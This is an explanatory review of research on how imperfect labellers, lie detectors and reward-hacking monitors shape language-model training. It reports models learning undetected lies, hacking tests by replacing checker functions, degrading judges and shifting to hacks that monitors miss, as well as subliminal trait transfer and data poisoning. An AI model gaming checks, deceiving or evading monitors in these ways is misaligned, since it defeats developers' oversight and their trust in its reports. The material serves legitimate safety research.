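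The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A model could collapse even if the checker almost never accepted a wrong answer at the start. One set of errors caused a collapse, while a larger set that included the same errors only stopped progress early. Natural errors in a checker can also lead to collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed.

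### A lie detector that helped to label replies

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a monitor for behaviour that people find hard to judge. They imagined a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth unless they notice the lie, and expensive labellers, who always notice. A lie detector checks every reply, and the expensive labellers review only those it flags.

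The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 invented situations. In one, an app's assistant knows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each situation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one, which directly contradicts what the assistant knows. The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset, with correct labels, and simulated the human labellers with fixed rewards:

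- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

An undetected lie is the best possible reply under these rewards, so the developer depends on the detector to make lying unprofitable. If its misses were random and its recall were t, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying would then have a higher expected reward than honesty only if 2 − 3t were greater than 1, that is, if recall were below one third. Cundy and Gleave don't give this cutoff, but it follows from their rewards. Their detector's recall ranged from about 35% to nearly 100%, depending on its threshold, but some models lied almost all the time even when recall was well above one third.

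The next table compares three of their models. *On-policy* training, here GRPO, uses replies that the model writes during training. *Off-policy* training, here direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a fixed set of replies. DPO teaches the model to favour the preferred reply in each pair.

| Training | Detector's recall | Average reward for a lie if misses were random | Replies that were lies |
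|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

At 57% recall, a model that lied at random would have earned an average reward of 0.29 per reply, compared with the 1 it could get for telling the truth. But the trained model's lies no longer resembled those in the dataset, and nearly all of them passed the detector and earned 2. The one-third threshold therefore applies to recall on the lies the model tells. Even if a detector caught 90% of the lies in a test set, a model that discovered a kind of lie the detector caught less than a third of the time would earn more on average by telling those lies than by telling the truth.

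On-policy training shifted abruptly from producing deceptive models to producing honest ones as the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught, increased. The models lied in more than 85% of their replies when recall was below about 70 to 75%, and seldom lied when it was above 90%. A developer could cross that range by adjusting the detector's threshold. When Cundy and Gleave allowed the detector to flag 0.1% of truthful replies, it caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. A developer who wanted to avoid paying for unnecessary reviews might well choose the stricter limit and end up with a deceptive model.

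High recall made the models honest even though an undetected lie still earned the most, probably because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what distinguished them. GRPO scored new replies with this reward model, which had learned from the detector's labels, rather than with the detector itself. At 95% recall, only 5% of the lies in its training data had gone undetected. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards, which made undetected lies easier to learn to distinguish, the resulting chat models generally lied more at the same recall.

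The honesty of these models therefore depended partly on a weakness of the reward model. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the recall a developer needs. But larger models also make lies easier to detect, and models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

### Less exploration and a tighter leash

Off-policy training was much safer in these experiments. The models lied in fewer than 25% of their replies at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. DPO trains a model on one truthful and one deceptive reply to each question and doesn't score the model's own lies, so the model has little opportunity to learn which ones go undetected.

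A model trained off-policy still learns from the labels that lies are often preferred to the truth. Cundy and Gleave say that the labels favoured an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 5% of the time. If the detector catches 82% of lies, the labels would favour the lie in about 17% of comparisons, close to the 15% of replies in which the model lied. However, their rewards imply about 12% for a detected lie, which would raise the 17% to 23%. The model seems to have learned the labeller's average error without learning to exploit the kinds of lies it misses, but off-policy methods usually produce less capable models.

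*KL regularisation* also limits what a model can discover. It penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from which training started:

objective = reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the model's replies, where p is the probability of a reply under the current model and q is its probability under the reference model. If a reply is now 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, ln(p/q) is about 3, so a β of 0.1 lowers the reply's reward by about 0.3. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

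In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the reference model seldom lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, on-policy training with β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, but the rate fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on a high β for protection, because they use ever smaller values when they train models to reason.

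False positives can also train a model to lie. A cheaper variant skipped the expensive labeller's review and penalised every flagged reply, including truthful ones that the detector had wrongly flagged. The results were similar for recall between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, lying became more common again, perhaps because the wrongly penalised replies gave the reward model extra information about the detector. These results are preliminary, and one unusual run contributed to the increase.

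These results come from a single dataset, with simulated labellers and lies that plainly contradict the facts. The exact recall at which models became deceptive probably wouldn't carry over to another setting. Cundy and Gleave also started from chat models that already had training in honesty.

### Real monitors and artificially random ones

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the behaviour to remove was *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its program. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten runs.

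The researchers then subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged an output. The two real monitors were a language model judge and a probe on the model's internal activations. For comparison, they simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of them at random. The model could not exploit a simulated monitor's mistakes, because they followed no pattern.

The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at preventing hacking and preserving what the model learned about programming. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness and uncorrelated errors matter more than its accuracy before training.

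Wong and colleagues' figures suggest that the monitors' recall also contributed. An output earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. On average, a successful hack earned 3.5 minus 3 times the monitor's recall. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread, so it earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55, minus 3 times the false positive rate. Wong and colleagues give the result for the 90% monitor. The other rows use the same calculation with the error rates the researchers measured or set.

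| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the 90% monitor made hacking clearly less rewarding than honesty. The judge was correct on 86% of a test set but missed a third of the hacks, so hacking would have earned slightly more reward than honesty even if the judge's misses had been random. The probe missed an even larger share of hacks. At least some of the real monitors' failure was therefore not caused by exploitation, and the 70% monitor's doing no worse than they did is weaker evidence than it first appears.

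Other results do show that the models exploited the monitors. In three runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other language models not used in those runs became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same outputs. Using a different judge for the final evaluation would therefore have revealed only some of the hacking.

A judge's test accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in training. The best evidence comes from two judges with nearly identical scores. Before training, Qwen3 235B had 85.7% accuracy and 67.3% recall, and GLM 5.1 had 85.2% accuracy and 67.0% recall. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but Wong and colleagues tested only four judges. Reasoning before giving a verdict improved Qwen3 235B's performance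 but worsened GLM 5.1's.

### Dropping every true hack still failed

A developer who worries that penalising flagged outputs could teach a model to evade the monitor might drop those outputs from training instead. The model then learns nothing from them and has no penalty to avoid, but a hack that the monitor misses still earns its reward.

Wong and colleagues tested this with perfect labels. They removed every true reward hack from training, and yet hacking became common in 4 of 10 runs. Their definition of a hack explains why. An output counted only if the model had replaced the test function, passed its own version of the test and failed the real one. Two closely related kinds of output stayed in the training data:

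- The model replaced the test function but also solved the problem correctly.
- The model replaced the test function but failed even its own test.

Outputs of the first kind earned the full reward, so training reinforced everything in them, including the replacement of the test function. Dropped hacks carried no penalty, so training never discouraged the habit. The monitor labelled every hack correctly, but the developer needed to remove the habit behind the hacks. This is one of several ways correct labels can fail to produce the intended model. A labeller with more false positives might have worked better, because it would probably also have flagged some of the attempts. Wong and colleagues therefore combined dropping with a low threshold in later experiments.

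Dropping outputs flagged by the probe prevented the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, but many runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, dropping outputs was no better than penalising them. Stronger penalties and lower thresholds suppressed hacking better but caused other problems. When the penalty was scaled to the probe's score and set at twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs degenerated into worthless answers that the probe didn't flag.

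One run shows that a monitor can lose accuracy even if the model never misbehaves. The researchers set the probe's threshold so low that it initially flagged about 60% of outputs, all of them harmless. No hacking developed, but the model learned during training to avoid the false alarms. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The developer would have seen a well-behaved model and fewer false positives while the probe was getting worse at detecting real hacks.

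Easier problems also reduced hacking. When Wong and colleagues used problems that the model could initially solve 49% of the time instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. This fits the calculation above, because honest attempts earn more reward on average when they succeed more often.

The researchers then combined easier problems and lower thresholds with either a more capable judge or dropping flagged responses instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, either monitor (the judge or the probe) reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that over-rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but the improved probe barely helped. The probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in its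 test set but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

These experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers knew each loophole in advance and could label its use correctly. Developers of larger models may face many kinds of hack at once, including some they haven't thought of.

### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning. Outputs flagged by a monitor change only a set-aside group of added neurons, which the developer deletes after training. GRAFT does not penalise or drop flagged outputs. A flagged hack receives the same reward as an unflagged one, so training does not push the model towards hacks that the monitor misses.

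One of their toy tasks illustrates the problem. A model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. The correct answer earns 1, but a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches all of these words except "indeed". The last column shows the reward after the task's penalty of 10.

| Answer | Flagged | Reward | Reward with penalty |
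|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | Yes | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without a monitor, the model often used both "actually" and "indeed". With the penalty, it used "indeed" consistently, and the monitor flagged nothing. A larger penalty could not have prevented this, because it would have changed only the second row. With GRAFT, the model learned to add both kinds of word during training, and deleting the set-aside neurons removed this behaviour.

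Ward and colleagues found the same pattern across six toy tasks. Models still hacked whether flagged outputs were penalised or dropped, almost entirely in ways that the monitor missed. GRAFT produced the least hacking in every comparison, but in these tasks it wasn't purely a routing method. To keep the model competent without the set-aside neurons, the researchers generated a fifth of the training outputs with those neurons switched off, and penalised any that the monitor flagged.

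### From 1.6% to 26%

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game called Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had to return both its solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by altering either. The researchers built a monitor that caught every case in which the model replaced the check with one that always passed, and no other form of cheating.

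Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. It used the detectable hack on 2.0%, and on 1.6% it removed the check on how it used the numbers. The monitor couldn't detect this removal. Penalties eliminated the detectable hack, but by the end the model was removing the check on about 26% of attempts. Penalties of other sizes gave similar results.

A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalty had worked. Ward and colleagues calculated which model, excluding GRAFT's, would look best to a developer who could see only the game's reward and the detectable hacks. That model had been trained with a penalty and cheated on 28% of attempts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this is a general problem. The information available during training is usually not enough to reveal which wrong answers a checker has accepted,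 or to guarantee that a correction will reduce them without also losing correct ones. Their correction relies on separate audits of correctness. In their experiments, auditing only some answers was enough to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted and increase the share of correct ones.

GRAFT reduced cheating to 1.6% of attempts, below the rate before reinforcement learning. The model also solved 79% of problems on a version of the game that made cheating impossible, up from 60% before training. Adding and deleting the same neurons without using the monitor's verdicts left a cheating rate of about 22%, so most of the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

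In Countdown, GRAFT seems to have worked mainly because the undetectable hacks never spread. Before the deletion, the model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts. That hack already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from trying others. This explanation holds only if the detectable hack is at least as easy to find as the others and earns at least as much reward. It doesn't fully explain the toy results, because in some of those tasks the undetectable hacks appeared throughout training and the deletion still removed them. Absorption, the tendency of missed examples to change mainly the set-aside part, may have helped, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for it as weak.

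### How much the monitor must catch

Ward and colleagues also made the toy monitors miss detectable hacks at random. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties at every level of recall, and often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it had previously caught. However, the models often performed worse on the intended task.

GRAFT was less effective when the monitor had a large blind spot. In an addition task with the same four bonus words, the monitor normally caught any answer with "indeed" and missed those with only the other words. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the model trained with GRAFT still hacked about 60% of the time. At the start of training, 14.7% of answers contained a bonus word, and 2.8% contained at least one of the other three but not "indeed", so after the swap the monitor could recognise only about a fifth of the initial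 hacks. GRAFT still worked after similar swaps in two other tasks, where the monitor could recognise a larger share. Gradient routing can evidently work despite some systematic misses, but it can fail when what the set-aside neurons learn from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate a fixed set of recorded solutions to programming tasks, instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the solutions involved reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacks and routed only those. When they later instructed the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks. A model trained on the data with every hack removed cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did the model before this training. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training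 run, and the hacks left unlabelled were random.

GRAFT can also interfere with the intended learning. Because hacks keep their full reward, the model may produce only hacks and never practise the real task. This happened in a toy sorting task, where a penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts more worthwhile. The set-aside neurons may also learn useful skills, which the model loses when the developer deletes those neurons.

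It is unknown whether GRAFT would work for a frontier model. Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks in which the model responded only once. The researchers knew every hack they were looking for, built simple blind spots and deliberately chose settings in which penalties failed, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. They also did not test language model judges, which developers are likely to use and whose blind spots are less clear-cut than a missing word. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others only for routing.

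## Harm that cannot be labelled one example at a time

A better labeller would have prevented most of the failures described so far. But a labeller can judge every item correctly, by its own definition, and still leave data that teaches the model what the developer wanted to keep out. Wong and colleagues' runs with perfect labels are only a partial example, because their training data still included outputs that replaced the test function. In other experiments, the remaining data contained no instance of the unwanted behaviour.

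### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest work. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

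1. The model solved the problems with an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model labelled the solutions, and the researchers then checked them by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest solutions.

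The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on honest solutions made the model hack less.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. In one passage, the model considered working around the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct program. The labels covered only the program, but training also reinforced the reasoning. With the instruction deleted, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked.

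A labeller that also read the reasoning would have caught some of this, but perhaps not all. The researchers judged seven of ten randomly chosen examples to be innocent. They also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. Every model still hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in, so part of the effect carries over between models. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the data, and the researchers suspect a less visible signal contributed there. They did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have helped to separate the effect of that signal from the effect of the reasoning.

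The experiment covered one kind of task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

### Traits that pass through numbers and paraphrases

The less visible signal is called *subliminal learning*, after a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises that paper's main experiment. A "teacher" model was instructed to love owls and then continued lists of numbers. A "student", the same model without the instruction, was trained on those lists. It then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

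*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the filter that discards any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers trained to be broadly misaligned and removed numbers with negative associations, but the students still became misaligned. Traits also passed to students through computer code and mathematical reasoning.

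Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, whose meaning a labeller can check. They prompted their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. One language model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, a word filter removed references to the animal, and a second language model rejected only about 2% of the remainder. Students trained on the paraphrases that passed still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

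The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased hostile sentences about dolphins. After training on these paraphrases, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, almost as much as before. A second check found that only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases softened or reversed the original meaning.

Some developers have language models rewrite training data. Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful web pages, and Bai and colleagues trained a chat model on a model's rewrites of its own harmful replies. Every rewrite could be harmless and accurate and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. The risk is greatest when the rewriting model and the trained model are closely related.

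### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates for a single training step. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. Its outputs on the training prompts then change by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one step of size η to match those outputs, it moves by

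student's step = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's move is

d · (η JᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

The overlap can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the trait changes the teacher's outputs on these prompts. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. The formula doesn't depend on what the outputs mean, so it applies to lists of numbers as much as to essays about owls. If the student starts with different parameters, its J is different too, and the overlap can be zero or negative.

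The argument's guarantee covers only the first training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the overlap throughout the training of a small image classifier and found that it stayed weakly positive and helped to cause the transfer. A proposed remedy reduced the overlap but did not stop the student from acquiring the trait.

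*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. For 4 of 16 animals, adding the direction to the original model's activations did not make it prefer the animal, and none of those preferences transferred.

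The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but it can also occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The next table shows how many students acquired a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, which were trained on neutral numbers. All rows except the last are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

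| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

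The last column leaves out students without a clear effect, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller.

Tang and colleagues also found that much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Frequency is a property of the whole dataset, so a labeller that examines one list at a time cannot detect it.

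Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the network instead of the original parameters. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when training all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues saw it in a 160-million-parameter model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far this limit applies to the results with GPT models.

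Whether a test detects a trait can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' students, trained with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. A developer who tested the student only with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the trait had not transferred. Testing only for the teacher's own trait is also risky, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait can increase more.

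### Preferences that pass through selection

A labeller that only keeps or drops data can still pass on a preference through its choices. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model chose among nearly identical versions of each image. The dataset kept every source image and human caption, but the model trained on it still acquired the selecting model's preference.

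*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes similar results for text. The researchers used a language model to select subsets of an existing dataset of preferred and rejected replies. Training on these subsets made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random subsets did. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the effect occurred even when the trained model was unrelated to the one that selected the data.

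This result shows that a biased labeller could change a model through thousands of choices that each look reasonable. It does not show that ordinary filters do this by accident, because the researchers chose those subsets deliberately to convey a trait. The same paper presents a way to detect this kind of influence by searching for the instruction that best explains the dataset as a whole.

### What a text says and what it does to the model

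A labeller normally judges what a text says, but the result of training depends on how the text changes the model's parameters. The effect of one small training step on a behaviour depends on the product of two gradients, one for the behaviour and one for the loss on the text, as in Kim and colleagues' formula for unlearning. Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters, and the second also depends on the prompt that accompanies the text, so the same text can have opposite effects. Training on Azarbal and colleagues' honest solutions reduced hacking with one prompt and increased it with another, so no label based on the solution alone could have been right in both cases.

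An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke et al. (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect by itself can become harmful when combined with clean data.

The content of training text is still a good guide to some of its effects. For example, a model learns a chemical procedure mostly from text that describes it or lets the model work it out. Content is probably a worse guide to effects on habits and attitudes, which a model can pick up from text on any subject. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic stress test, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

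This can also happen with data that nobody designed to pass a screen. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) studied UltraChat, a chat dataset that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The researchers gave a language model extra signals for predicting which examples would cause misalignment. Removing the examples it flagged often reduced misalignment in the trained models, although an ordinary classifier did equally well for one of the four. The signals still came from the content of the examples, so a labeller that reads text can improve by looking for likely effects as well as forbidden subjects.

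### Scoring examples by their effect

Some methods estimate a training example's effect from the model's internal activations. One uses *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can compute it automatically from a description of the trait. They collect activations from two contrasting groups of responses and subtract one group's average from the other's.

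To score a training example, the developer compares its reply y with the reply y′ that the model would currently write to the same prompt x. If v is the persona vector and a the model's activations, the score is

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A high score means that the training reply expresses the trait more strongly than the model's own reply. The *vector filter*, a version that needs less compute, leaves out y′ and uses only v · a(x, y), so it can flag a reply the model would have written anyway and would learn little from.

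*Influence functions* estimate how a behaviour φ would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. Without H⁻¹, the expression reduces to the product of gradients for a single training step. The behaviour φ is usually the model's loss on a particular test answer, so the method often finds examples that merely share words with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the test answer with a persona vector and measured how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

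| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two figures exclude calculating H⁻¹, which takes a lot of compute for large models. At these speeds, scoring the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus would take about nine months with the vector filter and 15 years with influence functions. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but for now these methods suit fine-tuning data much better than pretraining data.

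Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They used four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to mathematics problems. Training on such narrow material can make a model misaligned in general. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the trained model substantially less "evil", as graded by a language model. With the insecure code, training on everything gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100. Training on the highest-scoring examples alone gave an evil score about ten times as high, which suggests that a small share of the data can cause most of the harm.

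Concept influence worked best on every dataset. The two methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did, but were less reliable on the mistaken mathematics. The vector filter sometimes failed completely there, because wrong sums don't resemble evil content, even in the model's activations. Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that these two methods approximate concept influence but ignore how training would change the parameters, so using the vector filter is close to labelling examples by their content.

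On real data, the method that needed the least compute did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, 2% to 3% of which are toxic.

| Training data | Instruction following | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| The safest 5%, according to the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

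All three evil scores are very low on a scale of 0 to 100, so this was a mild test.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), filtering by influence changed misalignment more effectively than filtering by a rubric that graded each example's content. The researchers could not work out why some examples were more influential than others. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer may need to score the same data again for each new model.

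These methods work only for traits that the developer has thought to measure, and the signal from subliminal learning may be too faint for them to detect. Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent push towards the teacher's trait in the gradients, but they averaged over 1,024 prompts to measure it, and it might not be detectable in a single list of numbers. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which does not depend on finding a signal in any single example.

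## How to audit a labeller and the model trained on its labels

Recording which model wrote each piece of training data helps with harm that no single example reveals. Many of the other failures were more ordinary: the labeller missed material it should have caught or removed material it should have kept, and nobody had measured how often. An audit can measure this in seven steps. Four examine the labeller, and three examine models trained on its labels.

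Much of the method comes from law. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and it relies on software to find most of them. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies how to estimate recall from samples in such searches. It warns that a single estimate can lead people to accept a seriously incomplete set of documents as thorough, and recommends calculating a range.

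### Step 1: Sample what the filter kept

Reading a few hundred removed documents is enough to estimate a filter's precision, but its misses are much harder to find because they are among the documents it kept.

In the earlier example, a labeller with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate filters a corpus of 1 billion documents. About 989 million documents remain, and 50,000 of them are harmful, or roughly one in 20,000. A random sample of 3,000 remaining documents contains 0.15 harmful ones on average, so there is an 86% chance that it contains none.

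Finding none still sets a limit on how many there could be. If a share p of the documents is harmful, the chance that n random documents include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With n = 3,000, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of remaining documents that are harmful, which is nearly a million documents. Since the filter removed 950,000 harmful documents, its recall could be as low as 49%.

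A useful estimate needs a far larger sample. To measure the number of misses to within about 20%, an auditor has to find around 100 of them, which means checking about 2 million documents. A language model could check that many, but it would make errors of its own.

Standard statements about sampling error can hide this problem. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence usually means only that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents. The number comes from

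n = 1.96² × 0.25 / (margin of error)²

The margin applies to shares of the whole sample, such as the share a filter removes. Recall depends only on the harmful documents, and a sample of 2,400 documents from the unfiltered corpus would include two or three of those.

An auditor can find more misses in the same number of documents by picking more of them from just below the labeller's threshold, where documents are more likely to be harmful than at very low scores. The next table splits the 3,000 documents this way, with invented numbers for where the 50,000 misses lie.

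| Labeller's score | Documents kept | Harmful documents among them | Documents read | Harmful documents found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10 million | 40,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Middling | 90 million | 8,000 | 500 | 0.04 |
| Low | 889 million | 2,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

The auditor found eight missed documents in a sample of 2,000 from the top score band, which suggests 40,000 misses in that band and a recall of 96%, close to the true 95%. But the auditor read only 500 low-scoring documents and found nothing harmful, so up to 0.6% of the low-scoring documents could still be harmful. That is 5.3 million documents, enough to bring recall down to 15%. Sampling by score band therefore finds more misses than a plain random sample but puts a looser limit on the total number, so an auditor with the resources should do both.

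Score bands don't help an auditor find confident misses. If all 50,000 missed documents were pages in everyday language with scores near zero, the 500 low-scoring documents would contain 0.03 of them on average. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, most documents never received a classifier score, so an auditor would have to treat them as a separate band and sample it heavily.

The sample should also come from the data that remains after the whole filter has run, including any word list. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticises people in the legal search business who suggest that the learned classifier needs validation but keyword searches and manual review do not.

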